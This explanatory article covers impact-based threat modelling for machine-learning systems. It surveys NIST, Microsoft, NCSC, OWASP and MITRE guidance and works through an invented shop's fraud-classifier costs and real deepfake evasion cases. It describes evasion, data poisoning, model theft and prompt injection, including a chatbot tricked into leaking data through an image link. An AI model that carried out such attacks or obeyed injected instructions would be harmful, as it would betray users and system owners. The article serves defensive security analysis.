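# Impact-based threat modelling for machine learning systems

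## What a threat model is and where questions about impact enter

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what could go wrong with it, what its owners will do about it, and whether that was enough. Software teams usually write one while the system is still changing, because a flaw takes less work to fix in a design than in a finished product. Microsoft employees did much of the early work, from about 1999, and they had in mind ordinary software, in which programmers write the rules.

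*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, points out that a machine-learning model's decision logic is inferred from data by an algorithm rather than written as rules, which makes its decisions hard to explain and validate. The model can therefore be wrong about a particular case even when the code has no bug and no one is attacking the system. A threat model for a system that contains a machine-learning model has to cover these errors as well as attacks.

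### A model inside a larger system

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of a predictive model into two stages. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit example data. During deployment, the model takes a new input, such as a card payment, an email or a customer's question, and produces a score, a label or a piece of text.

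A model's output has an effect only when another component or a person acts on it. For example, a payment system blocks cards whose score exceeds a threshold, a mail server moves a message to the junk folder, or a clerk reads a draft reply and sends it. The harm from a wrong output depends heavily on this step. A wrong "fraud" label may waste a few minutes if an employee checks it before acting, but if the system closes the account automatically, the customer loses the account.

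A typical system diagram in *AI Threats*, a chapter of a security textbook from No Starch Press, shows the model as one of several components. The user's request goes from a browser to an interface that checks the user's identity and permissions, then to the model, and the answer returns through the same interface. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that other models and software agents increasingly use a model's output, so one component's mistake can become the next one's input.

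### The terms of risk

Suppose a nurse leaves a bicycle outside a railway station every working day, secured with a thin cable lock. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) provides the standard terms for describing what might happen to it. The guide is about information systems, but its terms also apply here.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as somebody cutting the cable and riding away. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit, such as the thin cable. Impact is the harm that follows in the world. In this case, the nurse has to buy another bicycle and arrives late for a shift. Likelihood is the chance that this harm happens within a stated period. NIST derives it from two estimates, the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attempt does harm. Risk combines likelihood with impact.

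Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attempted theft in a given year is 20 per cent and that the cable gives way in half of all attempts. The likelihood of losing the bicycle is then 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 per cent a year. The simplest way to combine likelihood and impact is to multiply them, so if a replacement costs $600, the expected loss is $60 a year. A stronger lock lowers the likelihood, and a cheaper bicycle lowers the impact. NIST prescribes no formula and allows an analyst to keep different types of harm as separate values. This is useful here because the late shift also affects patients and colleagues, and that harm is hard to express in dollars.

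Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* warns that some security specialists say "threat" when they mean the thief, whom NIST would call a threat source. A threat source need not be malicious. NIST also counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster, so the nurse who forgets to close the lock belongs in the analysis too. People also confuse impact with technical failure. In the example, the technical failure is the cut cable, and the impact is the expense and the missed hour. Each impact falls on a person or organisation, called the harm bearer.

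Specialists sort failures of information systems by the property lost. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to the information can read it. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the information or the system's behaviour, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues adapt all three to machine learning. In their scheme, an attacker violates a model's integrity by forcing it to produce the outputs the attacker wants, and its availability by disrupting other people's timely and reliable access. Vassilev and colleagues mostly call confidentiality "privacy", which covers leaks about the training data and the model.

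These headings suit attacks better than mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their taxonomy. NIST's older definition of impact is similarly limited to harm from the unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, and from the loss of information or of a system's availability. If a fraud model flags an honest customer's order without outside interference, nobody has disclosed, modified or destroyed any information, and the service is still running. But the customer does not receive the goods, and an analyst using only the standard headings has no obvious place to record this harm.

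### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security specialist who led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft, organised threat modelling around four questions and refined their wording between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he asks people not to rephrase the questions because rewording tends to narrow the answers.

The first question is "What are we working on?" A team answers it with a sketch or a description of the system. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead the team to re-examine everything that already exists, including parts nobody intends to change. For a machine learning system, a useful sketch shows where the training data comes from and what acts on the model's output.

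The next questions are "What can go wrong?" and "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack deliberately avoids asking how to fix the problem. A team may reduce or remove a risk, but it may also accept it or transfer it, for instance to an insurer. Deciding what not to do, and recording why, counts as a result.

The round ends with "Did we do a good job?", which covers whether the work was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners that includes Shostack, has "a good enough job" instead. Shostack accepts that this version helps organisations that are just starting, but thinks it distracts from long-term improvement.

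Impact enters at the question "What can go wrong?" Shostack kept that question broad so that more people could answer it and fewer would argue over what counts as a threat. He observes that executives and engineers often misunderstand each other at this point. Executives worry about outcomes but may not know which technical details lead to them, while engineers know the details but may struggle to explain what they would mean for the business. An engineer who says "Someone could tamper with the training data" and an executive who says "We could turn away honest customers for a week" may be describing the same event.

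An impact question starts where an executive would, with what follows from a failure of the model and for whom, before considering how the failure could come about. The team also needs the answer when deciding what to do, since nobody can sensibly accept a risk without some idea of how bad it would be. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, separates threats to a machine-learning tool, such as theft of the model, from threats the tool poses, such as a phishing email it writes, for clarity. Questions about impact connect the two, because an attack on a model usually becomes serious through what the surrounding system then does to somebody.

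### Three families of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a deployed model give a wrong output, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change its behaviour. The attacker acts during training, and the effects usually appear after deployment. Poisoning can degrade the model generally or alter its answers on a few chosen cases.

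Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or hide it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack works because applications join their own trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt.

### Three places to start

Two competent analysts can come away from the same system with different concerns, depending on whether they start from a list of attacks, a list of assets (the things of value that need protection), or the consequences of failure. NIST groups these slightly differently, treating assets and impacts as one starting point and adding known weaknesses as another. Separating assets from consequences is useful for machine learning, as a spam filter illustrates.

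A company might use a filter that scores every incoming email and sends those with high scores to a junk folder. The filter learns from messages that employees mark as spam or legitimate.

An analyst who starts from attacks opens a catalogue such as MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public and regularly updated collection of tactics and techniques against AI systems. For a spam filter, the analyst might note that spammers can reword their messages until they get through, take over an employee's mailbox and mark spam as legitimate so that the next version is trained on false labels, or copy the model and test messages on the copy. Vassilev and colleagues date work on the first of these attacks, evasion, to 2004 for spam filters, and work on the second, poisoning, to 2008. Government agencies also publish lists of attacks. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against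 AI systems* describes one from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that links seven classes of attack to eight goals an attacker might have.

A catalogue of attacks draws on other people's experience, and a beginner would probably not think of half its entries. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that working from a catalogue does not scale, because the analyst has to trace each attack through the whole product. The analyst also needs to see every stage of development and deployment, which is often impossible at a company that buys its model or data from a supplier.

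They propose starting from assets and name eight types: inputs, outputs, details or explanations that accompany an output, datasets, the model's parameters, the settings that govern design and training, the criteria for validation or monitoring, and the results of that validation or monitoring. For each asset, the analyst records how far an intruder could read it, change it or make it unavailable. For the spam filter, the analyst would note that anyone in the world can add to the incoming mail, and would check whether rejection messages reveal the scores. An outsider with one stolen mailbox could contribute to the training data through employees' reports, but could not control it. A spammer would like to read the error reports because they show which spam gets through. When a new attack appears, the analyst can compare it with this inventory instead of starting over.

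An analyst who starts from consequences first lists what could happen to people. A clerk might pay a forged invoice that reached the accounts department. A company might give a job to someone else because an applicant's acceptance landed in the junk folder. The filter might stop, leaving everyone without mail until the afternoon. The analyst then looks for causes. The applicant loses the job whether the acceptance was lost because of poisoned training data, a threshold that an administrator set too strictly, or drift, a change in the real world that makes a model's learned patterns less accurate over time. The attack list would probably have missed this harm because there may have been no attack, and the asset list might have missed it too, since the harm can occur without an intruder touching any asset.

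The page of consequences also has gaps. It contains nothing about how to stop a spammer, and it depends on the analyst's ability to imagine who might get hurt. The analyst could easily overlook theft of the model, because every email would still arrive where it should on the day of the theft.

NIST warns that the starting point of an assessment can bias it so that some risks never come up. Each approach considers the same factors in a different order, and NIST recommends adding a second one as a check. Microsoft's early guidance on machine learning did something similar. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), it listed eleven specific attacks and also included a question about which of a model's actions could harm customers, similar to those in later official question lists. Shostack liked the combination of very general and very specific levels, and said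 he had not seen the approach explored much.

### An invented online shop

The same reasoning applies to a business with more than one model, such as an invented online shop that uses three. A fraud classifier examines each order, and the payment system accepts or blocks the order based on the result. A customer-service assistant, which is a language model, answers shoppers' messages and can issue discounts, so a chat message can cost the shop money. A recommendation engine chooses which products each visitor sees. Its mistakes are the hardest to notice, because a visitor who sees a poor suggestion cannot know what the engine would otherwise have shown.

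## The published sets of impact questions

An impact-based threat model can start from three ways a machine-learning model fails. In a misclassification, the model assigns an input to the wrong category, either by accident or because someone made it do so. An attacker-desired output is a specific output that benefits an attacker and the system's owner would not have allowed. A loss of reliability is a fall in the quality or availability of the model's outputs across many cases, whatever the cause.

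For each failure, the team works through the same chain of questions:

1. What acts on the output?
2. What happens then?
3. Who is harmed?
4. How would we notice?
5. Can it be undone?

In the spam filter example, the filter labels a job applicant's acceptance as spam, and the mail server moves it to the junk folder. The company doesn't see it and offers the job to someone else, which harms the applicant and perhaps the company. The filter's records list the message as ordinary spam, so the first sign of trouble might be a phone call from the applicant. The company can correct the mistake until another candidate signs a contract, but mostly not afterwards.

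These three questions summarise guidance from Microsoft, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the software-security foundation OWASP, and MITRE, which publishes the ATLAS catalogue. No single published document appears to contain exactly these three.

The three failures overlap. If a thief disguises an order so that the invented shop's fraud classifier accepts it, the shop has a misclassification and the thief has the output they wanted. It still helps to ask about each failure separately, because each needs different estimates. For misclassification, the shop needs to know how often the classifier errs and what each error costs. For an attacker-desired output, it needs to know what the output is worth to an attacker and how often the attacker could get it. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes attackers who tamper with training labels so that a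 model learns to award people like them large loans, large discounts or small insurance premiums.

### Wrong outputs and how anyone would know

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists questions for security reviews of products that contain or depend on machine learning. The questions gave security engineers and data scientists at Microsoft, who seldom had the same skills, a way to discuss a system without learning each other's trade. Separate groups of questions cover the training data, the actions that could harm customers, and the suppliers and partners connected to the model. Every group includes questions about impact.

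Marshall and colleagues' questions on suppliers and partners include what a false positive looks like and what impact a false negative would have. A false positive is a case that the model flags but should have passed, and a false negative is one that it passes but should have flagged.

One question under training data is how a team would know if the outputs were wrong but nothing reported an error. Conventional software often stops or logs an error when it fails. But a classifier that labels a legitimate order as fraud returns the label in the usual format, and every other component keeps running normally.

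Under customer harm, they ask what it would take to make the model return a result that leads the service to shut out legitimate users. In one of their examples, trolls misuse certain words until an automated system bans those words, and the ban also blocks people whose names match.

Marshall and colleagues also ask whether the team could quarantine bad training data and return to an earlier version of the model. This question is useful, but it covers only the software's recovery. Restoring last month's classifier does not help a customer whose order the faulty version refused last week, so "Can it be undone?" has to cover the effects on people as well.

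*Principles for the security of machine learning* (NCSC, 2022) frames the question more broadly. Under the principle headed "What does your system look like if the ML component fails?", designers are to identify virtual, physical and reputational harm. They should consider what would happen if the component stopped working as intended, and if its error rate spiked during normal operation. An attack, drift, or inputs unlike the training data could cause such a spike. If the shop began selling in another country, its fraud classifier would receive unfamiliar addresses and payment patterns, and its errors might jump without an attack.

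The NCSC adds that a team cannot rely on the model to detect such a spike. A classifier produces scores in the same way whether they are right or wrong, so the team needs other evidence, such as complaints or a sample of decisions that employees check by hand. Current Microsoft guidance sets a higher standard, under which teams should find misuse through their own logs rather than mainly through users' reports.

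The 2024 revision, NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, keeps these scenarios almost unchanged under the heading "Model the threats to your system", but drops the request for designers to sort harm into virtual, physical and reputational. The 2022 version also named lower user confidence as a wider consequence. The revision mentions only damage to the organisation's reputation, so an analyst who follows it may have less reason to think about customers.

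### What Shostack found missing

Shostack reviewed Microsoft's 2019 documents in early 2020 on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He was glad to see the work and thought the problem was very hard, but he had several complaints about the questions.

He counted eight review questions about customer harm, three of which concerned trolling or bad publicity. He called the set "very Tay-focused", after the Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. A company that has recently had one kind of incident can easily overemphasize it when writing its questions.

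The documents contained very little on bias. Shostack's examples of bias were facial recognition that works less well for some racial groups and software that rates job applicants differently when their names suggest a particular race. Microsoft's list of failures included "distributional shifts", meaning differences between the training data and the conditions of use. Shostack thought this a poor prompt for thinking about bias, because a model can also learn bias from data that represents the world accurately. He acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere before releasing a product, but thought some redundancy would help.

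This criticism affects how a team should answer "Who is harmed?" A hiring model can have a low overall error rate and still make most of its errors about one group of applicants, which a team will miss if it asks only how often the model is wrong.

Shostack also wanted diagrams. A companion document on failure modes described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan looks abnormal, and stated that the attacker needed no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because an attacker who obtained and altered the image would still need permission to write it back into the clinic's image store before the model's answer could affect a patient. The sketch shows the steps between a wrong output and a harm, which a list of attacks can leave out.

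Shostack's last complaint was that a document full of review questions suggests that a security adviser leads threat modelling just before launch, when changes are expensive. He recast several questions in the future tense, so that a team asks how it *will* know if someone has tampered with the data. He also added a question about what the team will do to bring in each new data source. A team can ask impact questions just as early. For example, the shop can say what will act on a fraud score before anyone has trained the classifier.

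Microsoft has since moved some way in this direction. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to start with assets instead of attacks, and counts users' safety and trust among the assets. It lists reinforcement of bias as a risk that deserves the same attention as security failures. It also includes accidents, such as people using an answer outside its intended context or accepting a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot. One of its questions is which actions the system should never take. For the shop's assistant, one answer might be refunding an order that nobody paid for.

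### Discarding threats that would do no harm

The questions so far mostly add to a team's list of worries, but OWASP also uses impact to shorten it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* is part of the AI Exchange, an openly edited guide with more than 170 authors, and summarises its method in a chart with columns called "When" and "Impact". For each known threat, the analyst uses the "When" column to decide whether it could apply to the system in theory. If it could, the "Impact" column helps the analyst decide whether the harm would matter enough to treat.

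For example, attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's answers, but a company doesn't need to prevent this if the data is not sensitive. An agent that reads untrusted text is in theory vulnerable to prompt injection, but OWASP would leave the risk untreated if the company's only concern is a leak of its data and the agent cannot send data out.

The chart is based on a longer decision tree, which starts with manipulation of the model's behaviour. The invented shop can follow the tree for each of its models. Shoppers type directly to the customer-service assistant, which can issue discounts, so the shop keeps direct prompt injection on its list of threats. If the assistant also reads material that outsiders wrote, such as product reviews, the shop has to consider instructions hidden in it.

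OWASP then asks who trains the model, who runs it, and whether the system adds stored data or standing instructions to its input. Data poisoning applies if the shop trains its own fraud classifier. If the shop buys a model, the supplier might deliver one that somebody has already tampered with. Evasion also applies, because the classifier sorts orders into categories.

The next step is to ask what actions the model can trigger. OWASP's examples range from adding a database entry to closing a watertight door on a ship. OWASP also looks for the "lethal trifecta", in which an attacker can manipulate the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and some action can send data where the attacker can see it.

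The analyst then considers what an attacker would gain. A spammer has a clear reason to fool a spam filter. A patient who photographs a skin problem for diagnosis usually has no reason to want a wrong answer, although one seeking compensation from a restaurant might fake a rash. The same technical weakness can therefore deserve attention in one setting but not in another.

Other branches cover leaked training data, stolen models, leaked inputs, and text outputs that carry malicious code. OWASP tells every team to guard against overuse that makes the service unavailable or expensive.

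The method saves work, but its conclusions hold only for the system as it was when the team assessed it. If an agent gains the ability to send email, a threat that the team discarded may become serious, and OWASP warns that a change of model, prompt, tool or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. The method also starts from a catalogue of threats and filters them by impact, so it misses any harm that none of those threats would cause.

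### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The July 2026 version of MITRE's ATLAS groups attacks under sixteen tactics, each a goal the attacker pursues during an attack. The last is Impact, in which the attacker tries to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy your AI systems and data". MITRE's equivalent definition for computer systems in general is nearly the same but omits "erode confidence in".

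The extra phrase describes a harm that would not appear in an outage report. An attacker can feed a model misleading inputs until its owners stop trusting it. The organisation then pays to repair the system and to have people do the model's work by hand. In MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity*, the attacker damages part of a dataset so that people trust it less and waste resources correcting it.

Other entries fit the three failures fairly well. Evading a model produces a misclassification. Flooding a service with requests reduces its availability, and a related technique called cost harvesting is meant to increase the victim's computing bill. Attackers can also send data that triggers many false detections, which wastes the time of the analysts who check them. MITRE labels evasion as "realized" but cost harvesting only as "feasible", so the list is also of some use for judging likelihood.

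Most of these entries describe what an attacker does and leave the analyst to work out who is harmed. The exception is External Harms, which MITRE divides into financial, reputational, societal and user harm, along with theft of intellectual property. It comes closest to identifying who is harmed, but like the other entries, it applies only when there is an attacker.

### Attacks only, or accidents as well

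OWASP limits its questions about unwanted behaviour to manipulation by attackers and leaves ordinary mistakes to the people who work on the data and models. The NCSC also includes unintentional failure and drift.

| Source | Starting point | Accidents and drift | Theft and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Training data, customer harm, suppliers and partners | Some questions apply, but the listed threats are attacks | Several review questions |
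| NCSC | Failure of the model within the wider system | Included | Listed separately as privacy attacks |
| OWASP | Known threats, filtered by impact | Left to data and model engineers | Separate branches of the tree |
| MITRE | The attacker's goal | Left out | Mostly under Exfiltration, with intellectual property theft under Impact |

The narrower scope lets a team consider an attacker's motive, which is how OWASP can set aside the skin photograph. It also reflects a difference between accidents and attacks. Suppose a spam filter misses 1 in 100 spam messages by accident. A spammer who sends 1,000 different messages gets about 10 through. But a spammer who learns which ones arrived can send one of them 1,000 times, and nearly all the copies will arrive until the filter changes. The accidental error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker can succeed, and OWASP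 notes that malicious inputs often need different countermeasures from natural variation.

The drawback is that the decision tree, like the standard security headings, has no category for an honest customer's blocked order. OWASP recognises such harms, such as a wrongly declined loan, but places them outside security. Another team may handle them in a large company, but a small company may have no other team.

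Microsoft's guide to rating the severity of machine-learning flaws has the same gap. It covers only malicious failures, although the research behind it also covers accidental ones. The guide therefore provides a rating for a poisoned classifier that turns away honest customers, but not for one that does so because it was badly trained.

The NCSC's wider scope is more practical when something has just gone wrong. An operator who sees the error rate double does not yet know whether the cause is an attack, a public holiday or a broken data feed. Affected customers need help in any case, and the team can prepare that help before it knows the cause. However, the wider scope produces a longer list that is harder to rank, because drift has no attacker whose motive can be assessed. A sensible compromise is to list harms from every cause and then apply OWASP's questions about motive to the attacks.

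### Consequences of unknown attacks

Security specialists may object that nobody can list the consequences of an attack they have never heard of. A case from OWASP supports them by showing that even a chatbot that only writes text can leak private data. An attacker can manipulate the chatbot into including a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the data written into the web address. When the user's browser loads the image, the attacker receives the data. A team that did not know this trick would answer "What acts on the output?" by saying that a person reads it, and would overlook the browser.

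A defender of impact questions can reply that most consequences depend on what the surrounding system permits. The shop can use its assistant's permissions to work out the largest discount the assistant could issue, whatever an attacker writes. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make a similar argument for their inventory of assets.

Permissions also change less often than attacks do. The NCSC recommends studying the effects of failure on the wider system because attackers keep developing new techniques and nobody can guarantee complete security. OWASP advises teams to assume that prompt injection may succeed even after they have trained the model to resist it and filtered its inputs.

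The reply works well for discounts but less well for the image link, where the team has misunderstood what its own system permits. The NCSC itself suggested in 2022 that readers start by learning the known attack techniques. A team that starts from impact can therefore use a catalogue such as ATLAS for the second check that NIST recommends, looking for any known attack that leads to a consequence the team had ruled out.

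### Stolen models and leaked data

All three questions concern a model's outputs, but some harms don't change the outputs. An attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. Every answer may be correct, and the owner would willingly give any one of them, but the whole collection causes harm. An intruder can also copy the model file from a server without using the model's answers.

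Leaks of training data only partly fit the questions. If a language model reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the address is an attacker-desired output and the chain works as usual. In a membership inference attack, the attacker only wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and looks for clues in the details of the model's answers. OWASP gives the example of a model that predicts criminal careers. Learning that someone was in its training data reveals that the person is a convicted or alleged criminal, even if the prediction is accurate and harmless.

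The published guidance deals with these cases separately. Marshall and colleagues ask what would happen if someone copied the model or recovered its training data, and OWASP has separate branches for theft and leaks.

A stolen model arguably matters mainly because of what the thief does next. OWASP observes that attackers who hold a copy can prepare misleading inputs efficiently and without being noticed. A thief with a copy of the shop's fraud classifier could test disguised orders in private until one passed. If the thief then placed that order, the shop's analysis would record it as an attacker-desired output.

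But this answer leaves out a competitor who uses the copy and the people whose records were in the training data. The objection is therefore correct, and a team needs a further question about what follows if someone obtains the model or its data. The team can then ask the same chain of questions, except that it asks what a person holding the copy could do with it instead of what acts on the output. The answer to "Can it be undone?" will often be no, because retraining the model does not make a stranger forget what they have read about a customer.

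## When the model misclassifies

As with the spam filter, a wrong fraud label harms nobody until a person or system acts on it. If the invented shop's payment system declines an honest shopper's card because of the label, the shopper loses time and buys the coat elsewhere, and the shop loses the sale.

The path from label to harm is harder to see when the classifier labels a fraudulent order as legitimate, because nobody intervenes. The payment goes through and the warehouse ships the goods. Weeks later, the owner of the stolen card disputes the charge, and the bank takes the money back from the shop. The harm comes from what the shop does by default, so a team has to trace the effects of the label that lets an order continue as well as the label that stops one.

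### The cost of an ordinary month

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same, so the shop has to count them separately:

expected cost = (number of false negatives × cost of each) + (number of false positives × cost of each)

For the shop, a false negative is a fraudulent order that the classifier passes, and a false positive is an honest order that it blocks. The shop receives 100,000 orders a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent (all the shop's figures are invented). The classifier catches 90 per cent of the fraud and misses 100 orders. It also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the 99,000 honest orders, or 1,980. A missed fraud costs the shop €100 and a blocked customer costs it €10, so the month costs:

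(100 × €100) + (1,980 × €10) = €10,000 + €19,800 = €29,800

Honest customers who are blocked account for two-thirds of this cost, although each one costs a tenth as much as a missed fraud. Honest orders are so common that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Of the 2,880 orders the classifier blocks, 69 per cent are honest.

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all orders it labels correctly, is 97.9 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide to cost even in an ordinary month. If the shop switched the classifier off and accepted every order, accuracy would rise to 99 per cent, but the shop would pay €100,000 for the 1,000 frauds.

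### Errors that an attacker chooses

A thief looks for a weak spot in the shop's classifier and then exploits it with as many orders as possible, just as a spammer resends whichever message got through.

OWASP's *Input threats* distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for a specific one. An untargeted attack on an image classifier might make it label a cat as anything else, while a targeted one might make it label a panda as a gibbon. The distinction disappears when a classifier has only two categories. If a fraud detector labels orders as either fraudulent or honest, it can misclassify a fraudulent order only as honest, which is the result the thief wants.

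Marshall and colleagues rate targeted misclassification as "critical" and random misclassification as "important", one step lower. They compare the first to an intruder gaining remote control of a system and the second to a temporary denial of service. These ratings are a reasonable default, but they are based on the attack alone and don't account for the surrounding system. For example, even a random misreading of a stop sign may be enough to make a self-driving car crash.

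Suppose thieves discover a type of order that the shop's classifier catches only 10 per cent of the time. They all switch to it, and fraudulent orders rise to 3,000 a month. Honest orders stay at 99,000, and the classifier treats them as before.

| | Ordinary month | Month under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 2,700 |
| Honest orders blocked | 1,980 | 1,980 |
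| Cost of missed fraud | €10,000 | €270,000 |
| Cost of blocked customers | €19,800 | €19,800 |
| Total cost | €29,800 | €289,800 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The cost rises almost tenfold while accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy stays high because legitimate orders make up 97 per cent of the total and have not changed. A manager who watches only accuracy would see a slightly worse month. The share of fraud caught has fallen from 90 to 10 per cent, but the shop can't calculate that figure until cardholders start to complain.

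In the table, a missed fraud still costs €100, which is probably too low for a month under attack. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris separate the cost of a normal error from the cost of one that an attacker causes. Their example is a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money voluntarily or be compelled to by a court, but an attacker may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. They conclude that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

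Raff and colleagues use this distinction to ask when a company should use a robust model, one that attackers cannot easily fool. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose a normal model is 95 per cent accurate, 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, every attack on it succeeds, and all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues calculate that a robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05 per cent, less than one percentage point below the normal model's. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as a normal one, the same equation shows that the robust model can be about 8.7 points less accurate and still be worth using.

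These figures leave out the computation needed to train a robust model, which Raff and colleagues estimate at 100 to more than 1,000 times that for a normal model. They advise most companies against building a robust model for now, but make exceptions for banks, governments and firms whose models are built into other companies' products. They also think attackers are more likely to target a fraud model than a model that no customer can reach.

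Suppose the shop could catch 90 per cent of the new fraud by setting a stricter threshold. It would miss 300 frauds instead of 2,700 and save €240,000. Each additional percentage point of honest orders it blocked would cost €9,900, so it could block another 24 per cent of honest orders, nearly 24,000 a month, and still save slightly more than it lost.

Few shopkeepers would accept that result. The weak point is the €10, which might be a fair estimate of one lost sale but leaves out later sales lost when customers never return, and any harm to the customers who are refused. The formula depends on an accurate estimate of what each error costs, and that estimate becomes less reliable as the number of errors gets further from the range the shop based it on.

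### Why test results do not carry over

Before deployment, developers usually measure a classifier's error rate on a test set, a collection of labelled examples they kept out of training. This rate is an average over the kinds of input in the set, weighted by how common each kind is. It predicts future errors well if future inputs have roughly the same mix.

An attacker deliberately changes the mix of orders. Suppose the classifier missed 10 per cent of all frauds in the shop's test set. Only one in every 1,000 of the frauds in that set used the thieves' form of order, so although the classifier missed 90 per cent of these, they added just 0.09 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Once every thief uses that form, the miss rate is 90 per cent, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the test result was correct for the orders in the test.

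The test set may also not include the attacker's input, because the attacker creates it in response to the finished model. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals typically needs thousands of queries to find an input that fools it. An attacker with full knowledge needs roughly a tenth as many. Someone who practises on a similar model may not need to query the real one.

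A long search would be easy to notice at the shop, because each query is an order. At one attempt a minute, 10,000 attempts take about a week, when the shop normally receives fewer than 25,000 orders. A thief would be more likely to practise on a copy of the model, or to try a few variations by hand and share the one that worked.

Testing on live data only partly solves the problem. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies try a new model on a small portion of live inputs and compare it with the existing one before switching over. This can reveal that customers have changed since the developers collected the test set, but not how the model will perform against an attack that nobody has started.

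A test-set error rate can greatly understate how often a real attack would succeed, while the success rate of deliberate attacks in a laboratory can overstate it. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks succeeded every time when the attacker knew everything about the model, but at most 33 per cent of the time when the attacker's knowledge was incomplete.

The shop is better off trying a range of assumed error rates under attack. With 3,000 fraudulent orders a month, each percentage point of missed fraud costs €3,000. If the classifier missed half of those orders, the shop would lose €150,000. It can decide whether it could bear that loss without knowing which trick the thieves would use.

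Once the classifier is running, the shop can also check for errors directly. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions even when a company isn't worried about attacks, because the sample gives a plausible upper limit on how common successful attacks are. The shop would need to sample accepted orders. In an ordinary month, 300 of these would contain less than one fraud on average, compared with about eight in the month under attack. Unlike the gradual rise in errors that drift can cause, a jump this large should be visible in a single sample, provided that the employees who check it can recognise fraud that the classifier missed.

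### Evasions of deployed classifiers

Identity checks are some of the clearest recent examples, because a wrong match immediately gives the attacker access to something. People who open an account at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO submit a photo of an identity document and a selfie. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a man got past the bank's face recognition software with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had sent them in reply to an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam.

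In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. By then the number of accounts had risen to 47. According to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), criminals used them for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank, among other things. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that he must pay the bank just over €13,000 in compensation, or about €280 per account.

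That sum is a poor measure of the total harm because it excludes the money that victims of helpdesk fraud lost and the trouble for people who discovered accounts in their names. Forty-seven wrong matches would barely affect the average accuracy of a large bank's identity check. The fraud came to light because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man.

Spanish police made an arrest in a similar case. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a suspect who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to sign documents legally. His face-changing software failed briefly during a live video check and showed his real face. Both cases became public because the attacker made a mistake. More careful attackers may never appear in the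 records, so known incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often evasion succeeds.

The largest recent sum comes from Vietnam. *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* (Viet Nam News, 2025) reports that a gambling ring hired people to open bank accounts and moved gamblers' money through them. Banks required a face check for transfers of 10 million dong (about $392) or more. The ring passed these checks with AI-generated videos of the account holders, so the holders did not have to be present. Police froze more than 500 accounts and estimated that the ring laundered over $39.2 million between September 2024 and April 2025.

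Not all of this money depended on the false matches, since smaller transfers needed no face check. The account holders were working for the ring and could presumably have shown their own faces for the large transfers, but they would have had to be available each time. The videos let one person at a computer operate hundreds of accounts. Evasion mainly increased the scale and speed of a crime that was already possible.

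An older case shows how much the outcome depends on the rest of the system. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. The attackers animated stolen photographs so that the faces appeared to respond, and obtained $77 million by billing the government under other people's identities. Raff and colleagues blame the system's design as much as the model, because the office could have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key.

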